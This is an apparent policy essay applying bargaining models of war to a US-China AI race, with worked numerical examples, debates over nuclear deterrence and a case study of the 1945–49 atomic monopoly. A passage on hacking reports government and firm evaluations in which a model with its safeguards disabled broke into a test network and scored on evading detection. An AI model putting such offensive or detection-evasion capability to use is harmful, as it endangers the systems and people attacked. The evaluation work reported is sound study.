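The one-period result depends on p being fixed. In Fearon's model, A would point to its military strength and ask for more, and B would give way because fighting would leave it worse off. When Herrera and colleagues let the two sides bargain under the threat of force, war disappears from the last period. It remains possible in the first because the states cannot agree beforehand on how they will use the power that an indecisive war would give the winner.

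*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) found something similar with only one kind of power. In its model, the risk of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the division that fighting would probably produce. While the gap is small, the risk is zero, because neither side could gain enough to make up for the losses of war. Beyond that, the risk generally grows with the gap. But the states in the model fight only because neither knows how willing the other is to use force. So the gap is dangerous when something keeps the sides from correcting it, such as rigid institutions or uncertainty about the other side.

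Herrera and colleagues compared their theory with data on 325 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2011. They measured a country's military power by its share of the pair's troops and its political power by its share of the pair's GDP. The odds that a conflict would start were 8.89 times as high at a mismatch of 1 between the two as at a mismatch of 0, and the odds that a conflict was under way were 10.22 times as high. The ratio for conflicts starting stayed between about 8 and 12 when they added three separate sets of controls, which covered alliances, earlier conflicts, income, terrain and other factors.

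Those ratios compare two extremes that hardly any real pair comes near. An increase of 0.1 in the mismatch raises the odds of a new conflict by about a quarter, a moderate effect. The conflict data also include threats and shows of force, and most cases are not wars. The paper presents the results as correlations and leaves causes to later work.

The United States and China are not in the sample because they are not neighbours, but their figures show how rough the measures are. China has about 2 million active troops and the United States about 1.3 million, so China's military share would be 0.6. China's share of their combined GDP is 0.39 at market exchange rates and 0.57 at purchasing power parity. The mismatch between its military and GDP shares is therefore about 0.2 at market rates and 0.03 at purchasing power parity, and AI affects it only through GDP. GDP is also a doubtful measure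 of political power, since a country can have a large economy and still hold very little of what is in dispute.

A more serious problem is that power shifts only through fighting in this model. If the first period is peaceful, both states start the second with the same shares they had before. But American compute and Chinese electricity generation are growing in peacetime. The model also assumes that a war never reverses the order of m and p, so a state with less political than military power stays that way. That held in 719 of the 725 conflicts for which the authors had figures from before and after, but two trends that cross in peacetime could easily reverse the order.

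Herrera and colleagues point out that the models in which power shifts during peace, including Powell's later ones, have only one kind of power that changes. A model of crossed trends needs several sources of power, as in *A Theory of Power Wars*, and a forecast of how the balance will move if nobody fights, as in those older models.

### Long shifts and temporary peaks

The older models can at least handle a balance of power that shifts more than once. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, lets a shift last any number of periods and finds that a slow shift can lead to war if it is persistent enough. The usual condition for bargaining breakdown compares only the current period with the next, so it can miss a decline made up of many small steps.

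The same reasoning extends over several periods. For a date n periods away, the most the declining state can hope for in peace is the whole benefit in every period until then, plus whatever remains after the rising state takes its war value at that date. If the declining state could get more than this by fighting now, no series of concessions can keep the peace.

Suppose a state's bargaining power falls from 0.70 to 0.45 in five equal steps, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.99. All future benefits together are then worth 100. The declining state's war value today is 60. The rival's war value one step later is worth about 25 today, so the sum is 85, well below the 100 available to divide in a deal. The rival's war value five steps later is worth about 43 today, which brings the sum to 103, more than any deal can provide. The whole decline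 is therefore large enough to cause a war, although no single step is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same five steps do not cause a war because the governments care too little about the later ones.

Krainin also finds that when a shift causes war, the war may start only after a delay. Several years of peaceful adjustment are therefore weak evidence that a shift is safe.

Krainin studies a long shift in power. A temporary peak is a period in which a state's bargaining power is higher than it was before or will be later, and the best-known model of one comes from research on civil wars. Fearon (2004) considers a government temporarily weakened by an economic crisis, a coup or the loss of foreign aid, which gives rebels an opportunity. The government would gladly promise them regional autonomy, or its junior officers better pay if the danger is a coup. But everyone knows that the government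 will recover and then have no reason to keep the promise, so the rebels fight while they can. In the model, the war can last for years with little hope of victory on either side, even though both sides would prefer certain deals to fighting.

Powell describes the general problem as bargaining between one party that is temporarily weak and another that is temporarily strong. If American power peaks because of AI and then declines, the United States would be in the position of Fearon's rebels, and China in that of the government that expects to recover. An important difference is that a random shock weakens the government in Fearon's model, while Washington and Beijing might both foresee an AI peak and act before it arrives.

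### A three-period example

None of these models contains two opposite trends that both governments can foresee, so the following example is new. Its numbers are invented.

The United States and China divide a good that yields a benefit of 1 in every period, forever. The discount factor is 0.9, so the stream of benefits is worth 10 today. The American share of bargaining power is 0.55 in period 1 and rises to 0.70 in period 2 because of frontier AI. From period 3 on it is 0.45, because China's economic weight matters more by then. China has the rest in each period. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from the start of the fighting. Until the two countries settle, they split each period's benefit equally. For now, we assume that a settlement binds both countries permanently.

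If the two countries settle in period 1 according to their strength at that time, the United States gets 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 and China gets 4.5. Each government can compare its share with what it would get by waiting.

Suppose first that the United States cannot use the peak to force terms. Its AI models may be far ahead in period 2, but Beijing does not believe that Washington would or could do much with them, so it refuses to sign and waits for period 3. The two countries split the first two periods equally, which is worth 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 to each. After that the United States gets 0.45 per period, worth 3.645 today. Its total is about 4.6 and China's is about 5.4. China gains 0.9 by waiting, and the United States loses the same amount. In this case China is the rising state, and the United States should try to settle early.

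Suppose the United States can use the peak. In period 2 it could fight with a 0.70 chance of winning, so any division that gives it between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both sides than war. Its threat to fight is believable because fighting in period 2 is worth 6.0 to the United States at that point, while letting the peak pass and settling in period 3 is worth only 4.55. So China settles in period 2. The United States gets 0.5 in period 1 and between 0.6 and 0.8 in every later period, for a total of 5.9 to 7.7, and China gets a total of 2.3 to 4.1. In this case the United States gains by waiting, even on the worst terms in that range, and China should try to settle before the peak.

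| When the two countries settle | Worth to the United States | Worth to China | State that prefers this to a deal in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1, at present strength | 5.5 | 4.5 | |
| Period 3, because the peak is not usable | 4.6 | 5.4 | China |
| Period 2, because the peak is usable | 5.9 to 7.7 | 2.3 to 4.1 | United States |

Both cases use the same forecast of AI and economic growth. They differ only in how useful the AI lead is in period 2, and that difference determines which country is the rising state. Knowing the exact path of every measure of compute, output and electricity would therefore not be enough to tell which government should hurry.

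Bargaining power is defined by what a state can obtain, so a peak that cannot be used is not, strictly speaking, a peak in bargaining power. The figure of 0.70 would then be an impression people get from the AI lead. But it is hard for governments to tell the difference in advance, when they can see the lead and have to guess what it could be used to obtain.

The country that gains by waiting may still accept an early deal. Delay destroys nothing in this example, so China would be just as happy to sign in period 1 if the agreement gave it 54 percent of the good from the start. It refuses only terms that reflect the balance in period 1. If the peak is usable and the two countries would settle at the midpoint of the range in period 2, the United States would want 68 percent in period 1. A settlement signed in period 1 could therefore give the United States 46 percent or 68 percent, depending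 on what both sides believe about the peak. If an unsettled rivalry wastes money or creates dangers for both, they have a reason to sign early on the terms they both foresee.

### If no agreement binds

Suppose now that the two governments can divide each period's benefit in any way they like but cannot bind themselves for later periods.

In period 2 the United States is about to decline, so the first term in Powell's condition is its war value, (0.70 − 0.10) × 10 = 6.0. The second term is China's war value in period 3, (0.55 − 0.10) × 10 = 4.5, or 4.05 when discounted to period 2. The two terms sum to 10.05, just over the 10 available. The best peace China could credibly offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95 to the United States, 0.05 less than it expects from war, so the United States may fight at its peak.

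The gap is tiny, but 5.95 is the most optimistic figure for peace because it is calculated with the United States getting 0.55 of the good from period 3 on. If the United States got 0.45, which matches its bargaining power by then, peace would be worth only 5.05.

China can foresee this in period 1. If war comes at the American peak, China's expected payoff is (0.30 − 0.10) × 10 = 2.0. Even if the United States first gave it the whole benefit of period 1, China would get only 1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.8. If China fights in period 1, when its chance of winning is still 0.45, its expected payoff is 3.5. So in this example China attacks first, to escape a war that the United States would start at its peak because it expects to decline afterward.

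Applying the condition to period 1 alone would miss this. China's war value of 3.5 and the discounted American war value of 5.4 add up to 8.9, which would leave ample room for peace if the total of 10 were assured. But that total is available only if peace also holds afterwards. Powell's general result is that some costly breakdown is certain if every peaceful path meets the condition at some point, though the breakdown need not come at that point.

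China attacks early only because it still has something to lose. If the American share in period 1 were 0.65 instead of 0.55, fighting at once would be worth 2.5 to China. It could do better by taking a large share of the first period's benefit and facing an American attack in period 2. The attacker changes from China to the United States at an American share of 0.62.

A promise of American restraint could prevent all this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary, because they will catch up in AI or gain strengths outside it. Such a rival needs the promise to hold only until its own position improves. In the three-period example, China would have no reason to attack in period 1 if it could rely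 on American restraint only in period 2.

That single period is also when the promise is hardest to believe. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government can show restraint today or stake its reputation on a public pledge, but an AI peak might change its incentives so much that neither would hold it back. An aggressive government could make the same pledge and wait for the peak. Patell and Guest think a credible promise is very difficult if the United States alone is certain to get the new capabilities, and more feasible if its rivals are unsure about that or about American intentions.

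### Changing one number at a time

The table changes one assumption at a time and reapplies the condition to period 2. The total available changes only with the discount factor.

| Assumption changed | Two war values together | Total available | Does the condition for war hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.05 | 10 | Yes |
| American peak of 0.65 instead of 0.70 | 9.55 | 10 | No |
| American peak of 0.80 | 11.05 | 10 | Yes |
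| American share of 0.50 after the peak instead of 0.45 | 9.60 | 10 | No |
| American share of 0.40 after the peak | 10.50 | 10 | Yes |
| Cost of fighting 0.15 for each side instead of 0.10 | 9.10 | 10 | No |
| Cost of fighting 0.05 for each side | 11.00 | 10 | Yes |
| Discount factor of 0.80 instead of 0.90 | 4.80 | 5 | No |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 20.55 | 20 | Yes |

The starting numbers lie almost exactly on the boundary between peace and war, and a small change in any of them moves the result across it, so war is not a firm prediction. For very patient governments, war again requires only that the fall after the peak (0.25) be larger than the combined cost of fighting per period (0.20). Two nuclear powers would normally expect a war to cost far more than that, so the numbers fit sabotage or an embargo better.

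A permanent American rise to 0.70 would be safer than a temporary one. In period 2 the United States would have no decline to fear and so no reason to fight. In period 1 the war values would still add up to 8.9, but the full 10 would be available to divide, so China would get steadily worse terms but would not attack. The danger in the example comes from the fall that follows the peak, and the rise adds to it by giving China a reason to attack first.

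This holds only for moderate rises. If the American share went above 0.82 and stayed there, China would prefer to fight in period 1. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. If the American share went to 1, the two war values would add up to 3.5 + 8.1 = 11.6, and China would have a strong motive for preventive action, which is force, sabotage or economic restriction used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

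The earlier result about which country gains by delaying a binding settlement is much less sensitive. When the peak is not usable, China gains by waiting if the final American share is below 0.56. How the two countries divide the good before they settle hardly matters. Even if the United States received 80 percent of it until then, China would get 4.8 by waiting, rather than 4.5 from a deal in period 1. When the peak is usable, the United States gains by waiting even on the worst terms in the range, unless it values the next period less than half as much as the present one.

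### What the model leaves to evidence

No bargaining model can determine whether an AI peak would be usable, because that depends on weapons, intelligence and nerve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

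In the three-period example, if Fearon is right about countermeasures, the United States cannot use its peak and time favours China. If spies only shorten the peak, the United States can still use it while it lasts, and the prospect of losing it soon gives the United States a reason to fight.

Governments can choose a policy without certainty on this point. Suppose both sides assign the same probability to the peak being usable and would settle in the middle of the range if it is. Waiting then benefits the United States if that probability is above about 41 percent, and China if it is below. If they would instead settle on the worst terms for the United States, the threshold rises to 69 percent.

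The date of the peak matters because the United States has to accept an equal split until then. If the United States would get 0.6 of the good at the peak, waiting is better than a deal today only if the peak is at most six periods away. If it would get 0.7, the limit is thirteen periods. The length of a period in months or years is an empirical question, and it depends on how quickly either government could turn a change in strength into a new demand.

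Both wars in the example depend on expectations. The United States fights in period 2 only if it expects its power to decline soon. If it thought the peak would last, it would settle for 0.70 and be surprised by the decline later. China attacks in period 1 only if it expects American power to peak and Washington to use that peak. Without these expectations, neither government has a preventive motive, however power actually changes.

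The two governments may also disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues note that such disagreement between countries is likely because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Suppose that Washington thinks the peak is 60 percent likely to be usable and Beijing thinks 20 percent. Washington then expects about 5.9 from waiting and Beijing about 5.0. Each expects more than it would get from a settlement in period 1, which would give Washington 5.5 and Beijing 4.5, even though their expectations add up to more than the 10 available.

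## Whether an AI lead or industrial weight gives bargaining power

A lead in AI or manufacturing strengthens a government's bargaining position only if it changes what that government could get when talks fail and its rival believes that it does. The argument that AI does this depends heavily on weapons nobody has built yet. Evidence from centuries of wars supports the argument for industry, but almost all of those wars were between states without nuclear weapons.

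### From automated research to a decisive strategic advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower all others. On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the number and talent of human researchers no longer limit progress. The best systems then help to produce better ones, so whoever reaches this stage first pulls further ahead. The leader also applies this research capacity to weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating. Eventually it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, enabling it to disarm its rivals with little loss to itself, close down their AI programmes and keep them from catching up. Any of these steps could fail, and the argument assumes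 that the leader keeps control of its own AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's lead was in 1991.

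He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup. At that rate, an AI lead of two to ten months, the range of current estimates, would equal two to eight years of ordinary military progress, well short of the coalition's 20 to 30 years. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if progress sped up fortyfold. Aschenbrenner does suggest that a lead of months could be decisive, but only if AI improves itself extremely fast.

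The Gulf War may also exaggerate what technology can do. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the losses were so lopsided because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions, which the coalition's better equipment could exploit. A more competent army would have suffered less from the same gap in technology. Iraq also lacked nuclear weapons, which might have deterred the coalition from attacking.

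### Hacking as the most advanced case

Hacking is the most advanced of these abilities so far. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted any way to break in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than they intended. Even so, Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

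This is strong evidence that a state with such a model could damage a rival's companies and perhaps its infrastructure, but much weaker evidence about nuclear forces. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that this slightly older model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52 percent on evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51. A state that wanted to disable an enemy's missiles before launch would need to stay undetected until the last moment.

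Hacking is also hard to use as a threat. If Washington told Beijing which systems it could shut down, Chinese engineers would look for the weakness and fix it, but if Washington revealed nothing, Beijing might not believe the threat. Hacking ability therefore helps a state more with sabotage than with bargaining. The advantage may be brief, because the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind in hacking. American companies are also vulnerable to the same methods.

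### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives

Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied the basic bargaining model, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not produce a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, as it previously had to. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade.

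A state with advanced AI could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroys all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. However good the AI was, the attack would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned, and nobody can rehearse such an operation under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give its government a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

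Destroying all of a defender's hidden launchers is difficult even when each strike is likely to succeed. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 less than 1 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance, it destroys them all 37 percent of the time, and with 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. The real outcomes would not be independent, because a single error in the targeting software could spare many launchers at once.

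The defender can make the task harder still by building decoys, moving its launchers at random, and keeping its command systems off any network. Fearon notes that an AI cannot predict an order chosen by a coin flip it cannot see. China could also put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where no American ship can hunt them. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

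Missile defence is also difficult because an opponent can choose weapons designed to get around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm the interceptors. A nuclear bomb also does not have to arrive on a missile. If criminals can smuggle large amounts of drugs into a country, a government might smuggle in small nuclear devices and hide them near cities. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

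Fearon grants that AI could improve the odds of a first strike for a while, and that countermeasures could bring a costly and dangerous arms race. In an intense crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to shut down an enemy's military networks could greatly help conventional operations. His argument would fail if AI gave one government highly effective mind control, but he sees little point in planning for such powers.

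### What critics of Fearon answer

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) disagrees with this kind of argument mainly about cost. He argues that a first strike has always been possible in principle but far too expensive. If a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, no country can afford a complete defence. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford a dense network of radar satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival would still pay the old prices for each new silo or submarine.

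Judging by Pimpale's own figures, such a large saving would be difficult. In the accounts of two rocket companies, research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made both free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, a reduction by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would require most of the cost of manufacturing to disappear too. Pimpale thinks some of it would, because design and testing often make up most of the price of a satellite component. But his example of a 100,000-dollar interceptor that makes defence cheaper than attack assumes a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

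His stronger argument is that several moderate improvements reinforce each other. In the example with 100 launchers, suppose the attacker destroys each with 99 percent probability and its missile defence stops nine out of ten surviving missiles. If each launcher carries one missile, the defence raises the chance that nothing gets through from 37 to about 90 percent. But if a submarine survives and fires 12 missiles, the number a Chinese missile submarine carries, the same defence stops them all only 28 percent of the time.

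The speed of AI progress is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, because the countermeasures he describes take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. In that case, submarines in 2040 would face sensors that navies had not expected until decades after those submarines were due to retire. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, similarly argues that technology used to advance slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces, and that a sudden burst of automated research could be too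 fast for them to keep up.

But the attacker also has to build satellites and interceptors, which take years to produce and launch, and the defender can watch them being deployed. Some of the defender's options are much faster, such as dispersing its launchers within days or preparing to fire as soon as it detects an attack. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that a threatened government could let more officers order a launch, or install a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Such measures would preserve deterrence but make accidental nuclear war more likely.

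In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani largely agree with Fearon, though they concede that a very fast AI takeoff could change the answer. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon is. If the president had any doubt, a strike on those weapons would look too risky, even if the report was right. The attacker's doubts therefore make its peak advantage harder to use. But a defender that overestimates the attacker's confidence may still feel it has to act first.

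On this evidence, the US lead in AI looks unlikely to peak high enough to let it disarm China's nuclear forces, as long as AI's physical effects arrive over years and China keeps improving those forces. China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025 and was adding about 100 a year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The conclusion is much less secure if AI compresses decades of military research into a year or two.

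### What a lead could obtain without a first strike

Most disputes between the United States and China matter less to either country than its survival. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities to defend the country. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with a large AI lead to win more conflicts like this, where a nuclear threat from the other side would not be credible. If the United States lost its lead, it could still defend its own territory but might not be able to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

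Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker government can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. Beijing treats Taiwan as a core interest, so even a large American AI lead might not get it to abandon its claim, although the lead could help the United States defeat an invasion.

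A partly usable AI lead can make delay attractive to the United States without making war attractive. If the lead affects only half of what is in dispute, and American bargaining power over the rest stays the same, the American peak in the three-period example is 0.625 instead of 0.70. Waiting would then be worth about 6.1 to the United States if the settlement fell in the middle of the range, but only 5.2 on the worst terms, compared with 5.5 from settling at once. The two war values at the peak would add up to 9.3 out of 10, so the United States would no longer have a reason to fight before its power declined.

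### Spreading AI through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks it is a mistake to focus on who builds the best model first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry and take decades to have their full effect. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

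According to Ding, such technologies shift power between nations through diffusion, meaning adoption across the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading industrial power because its firms spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, partly because American firms adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes the difference mainly to education and other institutions that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

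In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding describes competition in AI as a marathon of adoption and argues that the United States is training for a sprint. If he is right, China loses little by being a few months behind at the frontier, because a slightly older model that runs in every factory and hospital adds more to output than a better one that few firms use. Jackson (2026) adds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI also causes accidents and disruption, and that a late adopter that manages these better could accumulate larger net gains than the first adopter.

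That does not make China the rising state. In earlier work, Ding found that China ranked much lower on measures of diffusion than of innovation, and surveys differ on which country's firms use AI more. China's armed forces have at least made adoption a priority. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 Chinese military articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Many discussed using AI to speed up the steps between finding a target and striking it, or to improve supplies. The articles also contained complaints about scarce data and commanders who know little about AI. They are evidence of what Chinese officers want to do, and their units' practice may be far from it.

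Ding's theory is weaker if AI can do much of the work of adopting it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI agents can already write the software that connects them to a company's systems. But Fearon's chapter supports Ding, since even a brilliant plan for a new weapon requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, also thinks that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

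If diffusion matters most, an AI lead produces a long, slow rise in power instead of a sharp peak. Under the bargaining theory, two states would handle such a shift through gradual concessions. But the diffusion theory rests on a few historical cases and explains changes over decades, so it cannot rule out a brief military advantage before the wider economy has adapted.

### Factories in a long war

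The war in Ukraine has lasted long enough for latent power to matter. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) describes it as a contest of industrial capacity and a testing ground for new weapons. An essay on the site The Republic of Agora (2025) notes that even Russia, which had kept its system for wartime production, could not make enough and relied on North Korea and Iran. In 2024, NATO officials estimated that Russia was making about 3 million artillery shells a year, compared with about 1.2 million for the United States and Europe together. The Western economies were more than 20 times as large as Russia's, so GDP was a poor guide to how many shells a country could produce.

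A war over Taiwan might use up advanced weapons even faster. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). The United States and its partners usually stopped the invasion, but American forces ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. In a longer war, the side that could replace its losses faster would gain. Air University's *US, China, and Russia Integrated Deterrence and Escalation Management* judges that American arms makers excel in technology but are behind China in production volume, and that the United States lacks shipbuilding capacity. China builds more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage, and the United States about 0.1 percent. Warships take years to build, so China's shipbuilding advantage matters mainly in an arms race or a very long war.

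AI may make large numbers of weapons more valuable. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and several RAND colleagues (2026) recommend that American forces use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, decentralised command and resilience to cyberattack. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from the study in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller force of better ones. In the underlying model, which dates from the First World War, if every weapon can fire at every enemy weapon, a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of their number. For 300 drones to match 950, each must therefore be about ten times as effective.

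The square law overstates the value of numbers when only part of a force can fight at once, as in a narrow strait or under heavy jamming. Size also did little for Iraq's army in 1991 against opponents with better equipment and training. China depends on imported oil and advanced chips, which an enemy could try to cut off. Nuclear weapons, on Fearon's argument, limit the bargaining power that comes from industrial weight as much as that from an AI lead. The United States has an economy many hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, but it has not been able to make Pyongyang give up its nuclear programme. Doubling China's industrial output would not by itself let Beijing dictate terms to Washington.

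Industrial weight can also give bargaining power without a war, when other countries cannot quickly replace what a state produces. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors and weapons. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some foreign carmakers soon had to halt production. That October it announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year in a truce under which the United States lowered some tariffs and postponed an extension of its own export restrictions. The truce had several causes, but the controls clearly gave Beijing something to trade.

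Such leverage weakens with use. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japanese firms and their government found other suppliers, and China's share of Japan's imports fell from about 90 to about 60 percent over the next decade. Even so, the episode is more concrete evidence of bargaining power than anyone can yet offer for a lead in AI models. The nearest American equivalent is control over advanced chips, which also depends on manufacturing. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls American reliance on chips from Taiwan a glaring vulnerability.

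### When AI needs factories and factories need AI

AI and industry can substitute for each other in some tasks. A good targeting system lets an army fire fewer shells, and a large stock of drones can compensate for worse software. If this were true in general, the United States could make up for its smaller manufacturing base with better models, and China could make up for weaker models with more factories.

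In many other tasks, each resource is of little use without the other. Aschenbrenner, who makes the strongest claims for AI, also expects electricity and construction to be the main limit on the largest data centers, and he considers China better at both. But China is short of chips, so its growing lead in electricity generation overstates its gain in national power. The American advantage in chips also loses value if data centers have to wait for electricity.

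AI could remove this dependence by running factories itself. If robots could build more robots, a country with better AI might overtake one with more industry, but it would have to start from the industry it already had. China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States. If both countries' stocks doubled every year, the United States would need 2.3 years to reach China's present number. If better AI let the American stock double every nine months while China's still took a year, the United States would catch up after about seven years. American allies such as Japan, Germany and South Korea could shorten that time because they make many of the world's industrial robots, but an AI lead of a few months would not shorten it.

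### The American atomic monopoly

The United States has been in a comparable position once before. From July 1945 until August 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union had larger land forces in Europe and was working on its own bomb. The monopoly was more complete than any present lead in AI. The United States also had by far the larger economy, so the period was a favourable test of what a country could gain from a temporary technological lead.

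American leaders hoped at first that the atomic bomb would make Moscow more cooperative. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to a conference in London in September 1945 wanting more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Soviet army occupied. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and refused to give way, and the conference ended without agreement. That December Byrnes accepted a deal in which each government would add two opposition politicians, and Communists remained in control of both.

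In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect all countries. No state could use its veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, but only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and agree on controls separately. At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan never took effect.

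The commitment problem helps explain the deadlock. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project first, then rely on the United States to disarm later. Gromyko's plan required the United States to give up its advantage before it knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs. Moscow also had good reason to wait, because it expected to negotiate from a much stronger position once it had a bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin was determined to have one in any case.

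Moscow did give way on some issues in these years. Stalin dropped his request to occupy part of the Japanese island of Hokkaido in August 1945, withdrew his troops from northern Iran in 1946 and stopped pressing Turkey for bases on the straits leading to the Black Sea. He lifted the blockade of West Berlin in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. Historians cannot say with confidence how much of this the bomb explains. Iran had promised Moscow an oil concession in return for the withdrawal, and an airlift had kept West Berlin supplied. The United States had sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin crisis, but none could carry an atomic bomb.

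The gains were small partly because the weapon was weaker than it seemed. The historian David Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. Its army thus gave the Soviet Union a way to retaliate even without a bomb.

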